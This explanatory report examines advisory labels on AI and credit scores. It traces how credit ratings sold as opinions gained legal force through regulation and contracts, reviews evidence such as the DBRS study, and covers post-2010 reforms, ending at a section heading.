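# Advisory labels on AI-generated scores: what credit ratings show about reliance, liability and incentives

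## What is an advisory score, and what do the labels on it say?

An advisory score is a number, grade or category that a model or a human rater produces as input to someone else's decision. For example, a bank looks at a credit score before it lends, and a recruiter looks at a match score before choosing whom to interview. An advisory label is wording that describes the score as an opinion or as non-binding, or warns against deciding on it alone. Vendors of AI products now routinely attach these labels, but the practice is older than AI. It has the longest record in credit ratings, the letter grades that specialised agencies give to borrowers and bonds according to how likely repayment is. For decades the agencies have sold ratings as opinions, while laws and private contracts have used particular grades as minimum requirements.

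### How credit ratings work

A company or a government that needs money can borrow it from investors by selling bonds. Investors want to know whether they will be repaid, but few have time to study every borrower, so rating agencies do it for them. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024), the borrower usually requests a rating, analysts review its finances and meet its management, and a committee votes on the grade. The agency then publishes the grade, keeps monitoring the borrower, and may change the grade later. A few agencies rely almost entirely on mathematical models instead. In most cases the borrower pays the agency, which creates problems of its own.

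S&P Global Ratings (2025) uses a scale from AAA down to D, for default. Plus and minus signs subdivide the grades from AA to CCC, and each step, such as from BBB to BBB-, is called a notch. Moody's, in *Credit ratings*, uses a scale from Aaa to C, with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in place of the signs. An Oxford encyclopedia entry, *Credit Ratings and Rating Agencies* (2020), matches the two sets of symbols. The last column below, from S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), gives the share of companies in each grade that defaulted within a year, averaged over 1981 to 2024.

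| S&P and Fitch | Moody's | S&P's description, in brief | Average one-year default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Extremely strong capacity to pay | 0.00% |
| AA | Aa | Very strong | 0.02% |
| A | A | Strong, somewhat exposed to a worse economy | 0.05% |
| BBB | Baa | Adequate, more exposed to a worse economy | 0.14% |
| BB | Ba | Faces major ongoing uncertainties | 0.56% |
| B | B | Able to pay now, more vulnerable than BB | 2.93% |
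| CCC, CC, C | Caa, Ca | Vulnerable now, or close to default | 26.12% |
| D | C | In default (for Moody's, typically so) | – |

Average default rates rise at every step below AAA, so ratings carry information. S&P Global also reports a one-year Gini ratio of about 83%. This ratio measures how well the grades rank borrowers by risk, and 100% would be a perfect ordering. S&P is assessing its own ratings here, but defaults are usually public, which limits how much it could overstate their accuracy.

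A credit rating ranks borrowers against one another, and its letters do not stand for fixed probabilities of default. Among companies rated B, 13.84% defaulted in 1991 but only 0.25% in 2007. *The ABCs of Credit Ratings*, a US Securities and Exchange Commission bulletin for ordinary investors, adds that corporate bonds have historically defaulted more often than municipal bonds with the same grade. This relative ranking is a good part of what the agencies mean when they call a rating an opinion.

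Ratings of BBB- or higher are "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade". This boundary matters more than any other on the scale, but default rates alone don't explain why. The average default rate rises fourfold from BBB to BB, but about fivefold from BB to B and ninefold from B to the CCC group. The boundary is important because of how people outside the agencies treated it. S&P's guide traces the term "investment grade" to bonds that bank regulators and market participants viewed as suitable for financial institutions, a view that later became law.

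In the United States an agency can register with the SEC as a nationally recognized statistical rating organization, or NRSRO, under a scheme Congress created in 2006 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024, according to an SEC staff report (2025), and the three largest (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) accounted for 94.15% of the 2.1 million ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. SEC staff write that registration is not a "seal of approval", although "nationally recognized" sounds like one, and that users must judge the quality of ratings for themselves. By law the SEC may not regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. An investor who looks up a rating therefore meets disclaimers from both the agency and its regulator. Brokers may add another, as Morgan Stanley does in *Credit Ratings* when it advises bond buyers not to rely solely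 on the agencies.

### From the rating label to the AI label

S&P Global Ratings prints its standard disclaimer at the head of its definitions. It states there that ratings are "statements of opinion" and "not statements of fact or recommendations to purchase, hold, or sell any securities". It adds, more strongly, that users "should not rely on them in making any investment decision". S&P cannot mean this quite literally. Taken that way, the warning would leave investors with no use for ratings, yet the company's own guide describes pension funds, banks and insurers using them to supplement their analysis and to set thresholds for credit risk.

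Moody's has a longer standard text, which its *Director & Shareholder Affiliation Policy* (2025) prints in full. The company calls its ratings current opinions, says they are not investment advice, and expects each investor to make its own study "with due care". It disclaims liability, as far as the law permits, for losses caused by its own negligence, though not for fraud or wilful misconduct.

Moody's now also sells AI products and reuses much of this wording for them. One is the Compliance Screening Agent, which helps firms check the people and companies they deal with. In the tool's disclaimer, Moody's states that AI generated the classifications, that they come from a limited data set, and that they may contain errors or outdated information. Customers must treat any scores, ratings or recommendations among them "solely as statements of opinion" and weigh them "solely as one factor in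 any decision". Moody's also repeats the phrase about due care and one's own evaluation almost unchanged.

The AI disclaimer differs from the rating label in two ways. Moody's says it expects bond investors to do their own analysis, whereas AI customers get an instruction that they "shall independently verify" the output. The word "opinion" is also used differently. On a rating, it describes how people arrived at the grade, because when a committee votes for BBB, some of its members hold that view. It's much less clear that a classifier holds a view, but the AI disclaimer doesn't depend on whether it does, because the customer agrees by contract that the output "shall be construed" as opinion.

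Moody's markets its products in different terms. In the prepared remarks for its February earnings call, Moody's (2026) told investors that it was scaling "decision-grade" intelligence to be "present where critical decisions get made". It reported that banks in Asia and the Middle East were cutting decision times by up to 80% with its AI tools for loan documents. Five days later, the company updated its contract terms for US federal customers. In those terms, Moody's (2026) states that its products "do not make decisions on behalf of the Customer", forbids customers to use them for wholly automated decisions unless the law allows it, and gives no warranty that they will prevent poor decisions.

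Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, since good input to a decision is still only input. But a bank that buys the tool to save time loses some of that time if it checks everything, as a careful reader of the disclaimer would. The bank therefore has a reason to skip the checking, regardless of how people respond to warnings.

### Three AI scores and the people they affect

Similar scores now affect people who have never bought a bond. A scoring company such as FICO uses a statistical model to compute a consumer credit score from an applicant's borrowing history, and a lender uses the score to decide whether to lend and at what rate. If an error makes the score too low, the applicant pays more for the loan or doesn't get it.

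A software vendor's model produces a hiring match score, given as a percentage or a ranking, by comparing a candidate's CV with a job description. The employer's recruiters use the score to decide which applications to read and in what order. Their decisions affect the candidate, who may never learn that there was a score.

In face recognition, a vendor's algorithm compares a photograph, such as a still from a shop's camera, with a database of known faces and returns possible matches, each with a similarity score. A police investigator decides what to do with them. If a match is false, the harm falls on the person in the database photograph, who may be wrongfully arrested.

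In each example the lender, employer or police force is the deployer, the organisation that uses a score in its own decisions, and the vendor is the organisation that makes the score. A professional bond investor receives the label, makes the decision and takes the loss if the rating is wrong. With AI scores about people, the vendor addresses the label to the deployer, but the loss falls on the applicant or suspect, who has no say in how much weight the score gets. (Bond ratings can also harm a third party, since a company with an undeservedly low rating pays more to borrow.) A label could therefore inform the deployer perfectly and still do nothing for the person whose loan or liberty is at stake.

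Vendors can ban a use outright instead of allowing it under an advisory label with advice to take care. Moody's federal contract terms, for example, bar customers from using its data on individuals to establish those people's eligibility for credit, insurance, employment or government benefits, uses that can trigger the US Fair Credit Reporting Act.

### Four kinds of wording

Advisory labels draw on four kinds of statement, and the disclaimer for the Compliance Screening Agent contains all of them.

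A vendor that labels a score "an opinion" asks the user only to bear in mind that another competent judge might disagree. The label does much more for the vendor. An opinion can turn out badly without having been false, so it is harder for a disappointed user to argue that the vendor misstated a fact. American rating agencies have relied on the word in court for this reason.

The warning "may contain errors" is meant to keep users alert, but it doesn't help them decide which outputs to doubt. Moody's, for example, does not state in its AI disclaimer how often the tool errs or in what kinds of cases. S&P's default tables are more useful because investors can see from them that the default rate for B-rated borrowers has varied widely from year to year. The general warning still helps the vendor, which can use it as evidence that the customer knew mistakes were possible and used the tool anyway.

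The hardest instruction to follow is "verify independently". The user needs time, skill and a source of information other than the score, and may have none of these. S&P's guide notes that agencies can obtain information from borrowers that the public never sees, so an outside investor cannot fully repeat the analysis, even in principle. The agencies do not promise to verify what borrowers give them either. S&P accepts no duty of "independent verification", and Moody's points out that it is not an auditor. Each party leaves the checking to the next, and the last is often the least able to do it. If something goes wrong, the vendor can point out that the user skipped a step.

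The fourth kind, "not the sole basis for a decision", concerns how the score is used rather than its quality. The SEC gives investors this advice about ratings in its bulletin, and S&P's "should not rely" is an extreme form of it. The phrase sets no upper limit on the weight a user can give the score. A recruiter who glances at each CV but always follows the match score has used two inputs, and so has arguably complied with the label. Such a score is a de facto determination, because it settles the outcome in practice even though it is labeled advisory. The wording gives the vendor a clear statement that the decision, and with it much of the responsibility, belongs to the deployer.

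### Reliance, liability and care

Whether such labels work depends on what they are for, and three possible effects are easy to run together.

A label might change reliance, which is how far a user's decision follows the score. Less reliance can mean more mistakes or fewer, depending on which scores the user overrides, or decides against. If a score gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 cases out of 100, a user who always follows it makes 10 mistakes. If a warning makes the user nervous enough to override the score in 20 cases picked more or less at random, that corrects 2 wrong answers and spoils 18 right ones on average, which raises the total to 26 mistakes. If the user instead overrides only 10 scores, 8 of them wrong, the total falls to 4. A useful label would reduce over-reliance, meaning following the score when it is wrong, without reducing reliance on correct scores. General wording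 such as "may contain errors" gives the user little help in telling which scores are wrong.

A label might also change who pays when a wrong score causes a loss, even if the user never reads or heeds the label. For example, a contract clause can shift the loss from vendor to customer even when the customer's staff follow every score they see. Courts may limit how far the clause can do this, and it does not bind an applicant or a suspect who never signed the contract.

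A label can also affect how carefully a vendor makes the score. A vendor that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to test its model, correct its data and withhold scores it cannot support. If a label removes that expectation, the vendor has less reason to do these things. It may still do them because a poor record could lose it customers, but that depends on whether the people who pay for a score are the ones who want it to be accurate.

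A label is most worrying if it shifts losses from the vendor to users without changing how much they rely on the score. Users would go on following the score and the vendor would have less to fear from a bad one, yet the label would look like a safeguard. A label could also do the opposite, making users check more and so exposing a careless vendor sooner. The effects on reliance, liability and incentives therefore need separate tests. This report begins with the credit-rating record, which bears on all three through the rules that made investors follow ratings, the fees that shaped how agencies produced them, and the lawsuits over ratings that failed. It then turns to experiments with warnings on AI output, which test reliance more directly, and to the law on automated decisions, which bears on who is responsible for an AI score.

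## How did ratings sold as opinions acquire the force of rules?

John Moody published the first letter grades, for American railroad bonds, in 1909, and for two decades investors could consult such grades or ignore them. That changed after the crash of 1929, when bank supervisors needed a quick way to judge the bonds that banks held. In 1930 the Federal Reserve Banks began using ratings when they examined their member banks, and Gustav Osterhus of the New York Fed devised a formula that reduced a bank's whole bond portfolio to one number, its "desirability weighting" (Partnoy, 1999, *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*).

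In September 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of national banks, ruled that a bank could keep bonds rated BBB or better on its books at the price it had paid. It had to write off part of the value of anything rated lower. A private company's rating now affected how solvent a bank looked. This is regulatory hard-wiring, which means writing a private score into a law or rule so that it has legal consequences.

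In February 1936 the Comptroller went further and barred banks from buying bonds that were "distinctly and predominantly speculative". In a note, he referred bankers to "recognized rating manuals" for the meaning of the terms. A doubtful bond needed the support of at least two manuals. Of roughly 2,000 listed bond issues, more than 1,000 failed the test. Bankers protested, and the Missouri Bankers Association objected that the government had delegated judgement to private agencies whose record did not justify it.

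The Comptroller, J.F.T. O'Connor, answered in a speech to Californian bankers that May. He said that directors were still responsible for their banks' investments and that his office did not intend to hand that responsibility to the rating services. His statement was in effect an advisory label, though it came from the regulator and not the agencies, and it made little visible difference. Gilbert Harold, whose 1938 book on bond ratings Partnoy quotes, wrote that a bond below BBB could "almost never be sold to a bank". Companies that had never needed a rating to issue bonds now had a reason to get one first.

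### From manuals to a list of approved agencies

The rules of the 1930s did not name particular agencies, so any firm that published a respected manual could in principle qualify. The SEC narrowed the choice with its net capital rule for brokerage firms, which it proposed in 1973 and adopted in 1975. A brokerage must keep a cushion of capital, which it calculates after taking a "haircut", a percentage deduction, from the market value of each asset it owns. The SEC allowed smaller haircuts on bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". It did not define the phrase, and later rules referred back to the net capital rule. The agencies the SEC accepted at the start kept their status, while a newcomer had to obtain a letter from the SEC's staff.

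By the mid-2000s there were five NRSROs. According to the Mercatus Center's *An Economic Analysis of the SEC's Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization*, Moody's and S&P held about 80% of the market and earned average returns on assets of 37% and 39% from 2000 to 2004, against less than 10% for firms in competitive industries. The think tank attributes these returns to the barrier to entry. The returns alone don't prove this, since a newcomer would also struggle to match a reputation built over most of a century.

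Regulators then used the category widely. Partnoy puts the total since 1973 at hundreds of rules and releases, on securities, pensions, banking, property and insurance. The rules for money-market funds, which hold short-term debt and aim never to lose money, show how literally people could apply them. A fund could put no more than 1% of its assets into a company's short-term debt if that debt had a second-tier rating. Mercury Finance, an American lender, had second-tier ratings from S&P and Moody's but first-tier ratings from two smaller agencies. Three funds run by Strong Capital Management held about 5% of their assets in Mercury's debt. They complied with the rule because two first-tier ratings were enough, even though the four ratings, read as opinions, showed that the agencies disagreed. At the end of January 1997 Mercury failed to repay $17 million.

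Insurance regulators tied ratings to capital, the money owners must put in to absorb losses. US state regulators sort an insurer's bonds into six categories by rating and apply weights set by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market* (Becker and Ivashina, 2012) reports that an insurer had to hold $0.30 of capital for each $100 of bonds in the top category, which runs from AAA down to A. The requirement was $0.96 for BBB bonds and $16.96 for CCC bonds.

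Basel II, the international bank-capital agreement of 2004, spread the use of ratings in regulation to other countries. Its standardised approach set a base requirement of $8 of capital for every $100 lent and adjusted it by rating. A loan to a company rated AA needed $1.60, one to an A company $4, one to a BBB or BB company the full $8, and one to a company below BB- $12. A loan to an unrated company also needed $8, so a weak borrower could be better off without a rating. For securitisations, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, the requirement jumped from $8 at BBB to $28 at BB.

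### Private contracts and the collapse of AIG

Private parties then wrote ratings into their contracts, though no regulator required it. Pension and mutual funds set minimum ratings in the mandates they gave their managers, and lenders put rating tests into loan covenants, the conditions a borrower must meet for the life of a loan. Swaps are contracts in which two parties exchange payments over time, and Partnoy describes swap agreements from the 1990s that based the collateral a party had to post on its credit rating. Each clause made sense by itself, because a firm that trades with hundreds of others can't analyse them all, and a rating is cheap, public and hard for the other side to dispute.

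American International Group (AIG) was an insurer with a very high credit rating. In 1997 its subsidiaries were selling default insurance to the clearing houses of derivatives exchanges in London and Chicago. By the mid-2000s one of its units was selling credit default swaps, which pay out if a bond fails, on tens of billions of dollars of securities backed partly by subprime mortgages. Many of the contracts required AIG to post collateral if those securities lost value, and to post more if its own rating fell.

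On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, S&P, Moody's and Fitch all downgraded AIG. The company estimated that it needed more than $20 billion at short notice for collateral and for contracts that its counterparties could now end. It did not have the money, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. AIG was already in serious trouble, and the downgrades did not create its losses, but they made the cash due within a week. The agencies had published an opinion about whether AIG could pay its debts, and because AIG's contracts tied its obligations to its ratings, that opinion reduced its ability to pay.

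Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017), in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies*, discuss triggers of this kind as one source of "feedback", in which a rating changes the risk it is meant to measure. They also argue that sharing ratings is efficient because it saves every investor from repeating the same analysis. They warn, however, that a shared judgement can be wrong for everybody at once, and that this danger is greater when rules oblige people to use it. The official inquiry into the financial crisis, quoted in Partnoy (2017), *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, found that investors had often relied on ratings blindly, but in some cases were "obligated to use them".

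### Two theories of why ratings matter

Better warnings might make people more careful if they follow a rating because they trust it, but warnings are irrelevant if they follow it because a rule gives it financial consequences. Scholars have a theory for each case.

In the older theory, an agency has no power over anyone and depends on its reputational capital. Investors use its grades only because its past grades have proved useful. If it sells good grades to bad borrowers, investors stop believing it, borrowers stop paying for its grades, and the business fails, so the need to protect its reputation keeps it careful. The theory predicts that ratings will matter most when they contain new information, that an agency whose accuracy declines will lose business, and that a change in an agency's legal status will not affect bond prices.

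Partnoy calls his alternative the "regulatory license" and explains it with an imaginary meat inspector, Upton Sinclair, Inc. At first, butchers pay Upton for its grades because shoppers have learned to trust them. Then the government decides that shoppers may buy only Grade A meat, and that only a few approved firms, including Upton, may award the grade. Butchers now need the grade even if it carries no information about the meat. Upton can charge more, and it can pass meat padded with fat and filler as long as the government keeps it on the approved list, so its reputation matters less with shoppers and more with the regulator.

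Partnoy's theory predicts that demand for ratings will grow when rules that rely on them multiply, even if the ratings are getting worse, and that borrowers will cluster just above whatever cutoff the rules set. Partnoy finds both patterns. The agencies' importance grew in the 1930s and again from the mid-1970s, the two periods when regulators wrote ratings into rules, and grew little in between. In 1997 insurers submitted a batch of new capital trusts to the two big agencies, and over half were rated exactly one notch above speculative grade. The Argentine oil company YPF won an investment-grade rating for a $400 million note, higher than Argentina's own, after buying protection against a fall in the oil price and passing it to the bondholders.

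He concedes that such examples are anecdotes. A more serious problem is that safer companies have better ratings and lower borrowing costs, so a link between the two fits both theories equally well. A proper test needs a rating that gains legal force without any change in the information behind it.

### The DBRS test

On 24 February 2003, the SEC's staff recognised a fourth rating agency, the Canadian firm Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). DBRS had been publishing ratings for years, so investors already knew its opinions, but from that day its ratings also counted under American rules.

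Kisgen and Strahan (2009), in *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, took the 90 bonds, from 42 non-financial companies, that had a DBRS rating in January 2003. They turned each letter grade into a number, with AAA as 1, AA+ as 2 and so on, and measured how far DBRS differed from the average of Moody's and S&P. They then asked whether this gap predicted what happened to each bond's yield, the annual return a buyer earns at the current price and so a measure of what the company pays to borrow. For every month T from March to December they estimated:

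(yield in month T − yield in January) = α + β × (DBRS rating − average of Moody's and S&P in January) + error

The constant α captures the general change in bond yields. If legal status is irrelevant, β should be zero, because buyers had already taken the DBRS rating into account in January. A positive β means that yields moved towards the level implied by the DBRS rating after the SEC's decision. The results for December 2003 are below, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

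| Bonds compared | Movement towards the DBRS rating, per notch of difference |
|---|---|
| All 90 bonds | 16 |
| DBRS rating better than the others | 39 |
| DBRS rating worse than the others | −3 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| DBRS rating better, bond at BBB or BB | about 54 |
| DBRS rating better, bond elsewhere on the scale | 16 |
| False event date, February 2004 | −5 (indistinguishable from zero) |
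| False event date, February 2005 | −3 (indistinguishable from zero) |

On a $500 million bond, 39 basis points come to about $2 million a year in interest. The company had done nothing to earn this saving, and DBRS had not changed its opinion, because the study uses only ratings in place before the decision. The design therefore separates the legal force of a rating from the information it contains.

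Another possible explanation is that the SEC vetted DBRS carefully and investors therefore trusted its ratings more. In that case, good and bad DBRS ratings should both have gained weight. Yields did fall where DBRS was the more generous agency, but they did not rise where it was the harsher one. The rules explain the difference, because most of them require a high enough grade from one agency, or sometimes two. An additional good grade can make a bond eligible for investors who could not hold it before, while an additional bad one usually changes nothing. The rules also fit the larger effect around the investment-grade line, where many of them start to treat bonds differently.

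To check their method, Kisgen and Strahan repeated the calculation as though the SEC had acted in February 2004 or February 2005, using the DBRS ratings of those years, and found no effect. If yields tended to drift towards DBRS ratings without SEC action, the drift should have appeared then too.

The sample is small, however. The 54-basis-point figure depends on 15 bonds from 9 companies, and the paper advises caution about it. The effect also took most of a year to build up, which the paper attributes to investors adjusting slowly in a market where bonds seldom trade. That is plausible, but it leaves more time for other events to affect the result. After controls were added, including one for Canadian issuers, whose yields fell sharply that year, the extra effect near the investment-grade line survived, but the effect elsewhere shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence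 is strongest at the legal boundary, where it matters most to the theory, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Recognition also changed DBRS's business. It rated 46 of the companies in Kisgen and Strahan's data in 2002 and 165 in 2005, and the new customers clustered near the investment-grade line much more than the old ones had. Legal status brought DBRS customers who wanted a rating for legal reasons, but Kisgen and Strahan found no sign, at least in these years, that it graded companies near the line more generously than before.

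### How insurers use a rule they don't believe

The DBRS study measures what a better grade is worth to a borrower, while Becker and Ivashina study the buyers. Insurers were the largest institutional holders of corporate bonds in the United States, with $2.3 trillion of corporate and foreign bonds in 2010. Their capital charge for a bond depends on its category and is the same for every bond in that category. But some bonds in a category are riskier than others, and investors can usually tell which, because the riskier ones pay higher yields.

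An insurer that wants more income without more capital can therefore buy the highest-yielding bonds in the same category. Becker and Ivashina tested for this by comparing insurers' holdings from 2004 to 2010 with those of mutual and pension funds, which do not face these charges. Overall, insurers preferred safer bonds, as the regulators intended, but among investment-grade bonds they favored higher yields. Before the crisis, insurers held 63% of the lowest-yielding quarter of these bonds and 86% of the highest-yielding quarter, counting only the holdings of the three kinds of investor. The pattern remained after controlling for a bond's size, duration and detailed rating. Each extra percentage point of yield was associated with about 7 percentage points more insurer ownership.

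The bonds that insurers favoured did not earn higher returns afterwards, and their prices swung more, which suggests that insurers were not choosing them through skill at spotting bargains. Within the top category, the quarter of bonds that looked riskiest in the credit default swap market had a 6% chance of dropping to a lower category in the next three months, compared with 1% for the quarter that looked safest. Insurers closest to their capital limits had the strongest preference for higher yields. This preference disappeared in the second half of 2007 as the crisis began and returned two years later. The main findings are the same in the version that Becker and Ivashina published in 2015.

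These insurers could see that two A-rated bonds differed in risk, and they bought the riskier one because the rule treated the two as equal. They relied on ratings to comply with the rule and used their own judgement to take advantage of it, which is not over-reliance in the ordinary sense. A label reminding them that ratings are opinions would have told them what they already knew.

### When a rater has reason to stop looking

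Writing ratings into rules changes how borrowers and buyers behave, and it may change how the rating agency behaves too. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, by Opp, Opp and Harris, models when this would happen. In the model, investors cannot tell good borrowers from bad ones, but a rating agency can if it spends money investigating them. The agency earns its fees from borrowers who receive a high rating, and the fee a borrower will pay depends on how much the rating improves the price of its bonds.

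Suppose 100 companies want funding and half of them have sound projects. A sound project creates 4 units of value and an unsound one destroys 6, so the average project loses 1 and investors who can't tell them apart fund nobody. An agency that investigates all 100, at a cost of 1 each, can give high ratings to the 50 sound companies. Those companies gain 200 between them, so the agency can charge up to 200 in total, which would leave it 100 after paying for its investigations. If it skipped the investigations to save money and gave out high ratings anyway, investors would understand this and ignore the ratings, so no borrower would pay for one.

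If a regulator then favours highly rated bonds, for example with a lower capital charge, each one is worth an extra amount *b* to its holder, whatever the quality of the company. The careful agency now earns 100 + 50*b*, because it can charge its 50 customers for the extra benefit. An agency that investigates nothing and rates everyone highly earns 100 × (*b* − 1), because investors still expect to lose 1 on the average project but will pay *b* for the legal advantage. The careful agency earns more until *b* reaches 4 (250 against 200 when *b* is 3), and the careless one earns more after that (400 against 350 when *b* is 5).

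In this example, investors know that the ratings are uninformative and pay for them anyway. The unsound projects get funded, and the cost falls partly on the people the capital rule was supposed to protect, such as an insurer's policyholders.

In the paper, a regulatory benefit below the threshold can lead the agency to investigate either more or less. A moderate benefit makes each high rating more valuable, so the agency wants to award more of them honestly. If most borrowers are sound, closer investigation finds more companies that deserve a high rating, so the agency investigates more. If most are unsound, closer investigation mainly rules companies out, so it investigates less. The number of highly rated securities rises in both cases.

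The model shows that hard-wiring can destroy the information in a score, but it does not show how large the benefit has to be for this to happen in practice. The DBRS results offer some help. They suggest that the benefit is well above zero for bonds near the investment-grade line, and that a newly recognised agency kept grading much as before. That would fit a benefit too small to destroy the information, though an agency that had just won recognition also had good reason not to loosen its standards.

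### The case that ratings do inform

Hill (2004), in *Regulating the Rating Agencies*, disputes Partnoy's theory and argues that the agencies do a reasonable job of supplying information. In Hill's view, potential competitors and the threat of tighter regulation limit the agencies' market power, and the recognition system most clearly harms the would-be agencies it keeps out. Default records partly support Hill, since lower grades do go with more defaults.

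Partnoy does not deny that ratings correlate with defaults, but he thinks this proves little. He writes that anyone with access to market prices and a basic knowledge of company accounts could produce grades that track defaults by following the news and adjusting their grades. The important question is whether ratings add any information that bond prices don't already contain.

Kliger and Sarig, whom Kisgen and Strahan cite, studied a case that is almost the DBRS test in reverse. In 1982 Moody's began adding the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to its letter grades. It had not reassessed the companies, and rules based on the letters did not change, but investors could now see finer distinctions that Moody's had not published before. Bond prices rose where the new number was better than investors had expected and fell where it was worse, so investors evidently thought Moody's had information they lacked.

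Some agencies did not want the licence. Thomas McGuire, an executive at Moody's, told an SEC gathering in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in his business, and warned that "eight hundred pound gorillas should be careful where they sit". Partnoy finds it odd that a leading agency complained about rules that protected it, and suspects that Moody's expected to do well under open competition too. Sangiorgi and Spatt add that an agency may want to show that its ratings are worth having without a legal requirement.

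The two theories are compatible, and the evidence supports both in part. Investors learn something from ratings, and they also pay for the legal treatment that comes with them. Critics worry about the legal value because it persists when ratings become less informative. It also explains why removing ratings from the rules, as Congress ordered in 2010, required more than deleting a few words.

### A credit score in the mortgage rules

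Consumer credit scores also acquired the force of rules in American mortgage lending. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under government control, buy a large share of US mortgages from lenders, so a lender that wants to sell them its loans must meet their requirements. For many years, these included a score for each borrower from the Classic FICO family of models. For most loans the score had to be at least 620, and it also helped set the fee that Fannie and Freddie charged, which lenders usually pass on to the borrower. FICO leaves lending decisions to lenders, but a lender that would otherwise have approved an applicant with a score of 615 could refuse because Fannie and Freddie would not buy the loan.

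The parallel with NRSROs extends to pricing. FICO raised the royalty on a mortgage score to $3.50 in 2024 and $4.95 in 2025, and lenders who sold to Fannie and Freddie could not switch to a cheaper rival. The regulatory license theory predicts this, though the score is also informative, since borrowers with lower scores default more often.

In 2018 Congress tried to open the market by requiring a process for approving other credit scores. In October 2022 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved two newer models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company owned by the three national credit bureaus. In July 2025 the agency's director announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0. This added a second provider to the approved list, much as the SEC had added DBRS to its own. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still had to adapt their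 systems, and at the start of 2026 lenders were still delivering mainly Classic FICO scores.

In November 2025, Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for loans that go through its automated underwriting software. The software now uses the borrower's whole credit file to decide whether the loan qualifies. Lenders must still supply a score, and Fannie Mae's fee still depends on it.

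## What happened when regulators tried to stop relying on ratings?

In July 2010 Congress ordered federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law on the financial crisis, gave every federal agency a year to search its regulations for tests of creditworthiness and mentions of ratings. Each agency then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness it thought appropriate.

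Congress barred federal rules from treating a credit rating as the final measure of creditworthiness, but it did not choose a replacement. Banks and others could still consult ratings.

### What the federal agencies used instead

The agencies chose quite different replacements, and finished much later than Congress had intended.

| Rule | Old test | New test | Who now makes the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
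| Short-form registration of bond sales (SEC, 2011) | Investment-grade rating | The issuer has sold $1 billion of registered non-convertible securities in three years, or meets one of several alternatives | Nobody: it is a matter of record |
| Bonds that national banks may buy (Comptroller of the Currency, 2012) | Investment-grade rating | The issuer has adequate capacity to pay for the life of the bond | The bank |
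| Capital for securitisations (bank regulators, 2013) | Rating of the bond | A formula based on the underlying loans | Nobody, once the data are in |
| Brokerage capital (SEC, 2013) | High rating from NRSROs | The bond carries minimal credit risk | The brokerage, under written procedures |
| Money-market funds (SEC, 2015) | High short-term rating | The debt carries minimal credit risk | The fund's board |
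| Trading by underwriters during a bond sale (SEC, 2023) | Investment-grade rating | A statistical model puts the chance of default within a year below 0.055% | Whoever runs the model |

In 1936 the Comptroller's office told bankers to consult rating manuals. In 2012 it told them to decide for themselves whether an issuer had "adequate capacity to meet financial commitments". S&P defines BBB in almost the same words, so the standard for acceptable bonds stayed roughly the same, but bank staff now had to judge which bonds met it. The office's guidance allowed banks to keep using ratings but not to rely on them exclusively. Many advisory labels carry the same instruction, but in banking an examiner can ask to see the rest of the analysis.

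That analysis costs money. A large bank already employs people who study borrowers, but a small one may have to hire them or buy the analysis. The SEC recognised this problem when it rewrote its capital rule for brokerages, and it lets a firm skip assessing its bonds if it takes a larger deduction from their value.

Bank regulators could not leave securitisations to each bank's own judgement so easily, because a bank that sets its own capital requirement has an obvious reason to be optimistic. Their formula starts with K, the capital that the underlying loans would need if the bank held them directly, and W, the share of those loans in serious arrears or default. It combines them as follows:

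adjusted requirement = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W

The formula sets the capital for each slice of the securitisation according to which losses the slice absorbs. Suppose K is 8% and every borrower is up to date. A slice that absorbs losses between 8% and 12% of the pool needs about $63 of capital per $100, while a slice that loses money only once losses exceed 20% of the pool needs the minimum of $1.60. If a tenth of the loans then fall seriously behind, the adjusted requirement rises to 0.9 × 8% + 0.5 × 10% = 12.2%. The lower slice now needs the full $100 and the upper one about $2.12.

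Anyone with the loan data can check this calculation, and no one can shop around for a more favorable result. But the formula treats careful and careless lending much alike until borrowers start to miss payments. For ordinary loans to companies, the 2013 rules required $8 of capital per $100 lent regardless of the borrower's risk, whereas Basel II had required $1.60 if the borrower was rated AA. A bank subject to the flat requirement has some reason to prefer riskier companies, since they pay more interest and lending to them requires no more capital.

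### How much reliance survived

Partnoy argued in his 2017 article that mechanical reliance, in which people act on the grade without analysing the borrower, had survived the reform. That claim describes federal regulations less well now than it did then, because none of the six rules in the table still contains a rating test. The SEC removed the last of these tests in 2023, thirteen years after the Act.

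Ratings remained in use after section 939A, partly because it covered only regulations. It left alone the private mandates, loan covenants and collateral clauses that had also made ratings matter. Companies that compile bond indices still use ratings to decide which bonds count as investment grade, and funds that track the indices buy accordingly. The Federal Reserve also turned to ratings in March 2020, when the pandemic froze bond markets. It announced that it would support the market for corporate bonds, and limited its purchases mainly to companies rated at least BBB- on 22 March. An emergency lending programme is not a regulation in the sense of section 939A, but the Fed needed a test that it could apply to hundreds of companies within weeks, and ratings were already available.

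The largest exception is insurance. The states regulate American insurers, and section 939A binds only federal agencies. State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes common standards. In *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026), NAIC staff contrast the states with regulators that are barred by law from relying on ratings, and explain that using ratings saves the states from modeling every bond themselves.

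### How a rating becomes a capital charge

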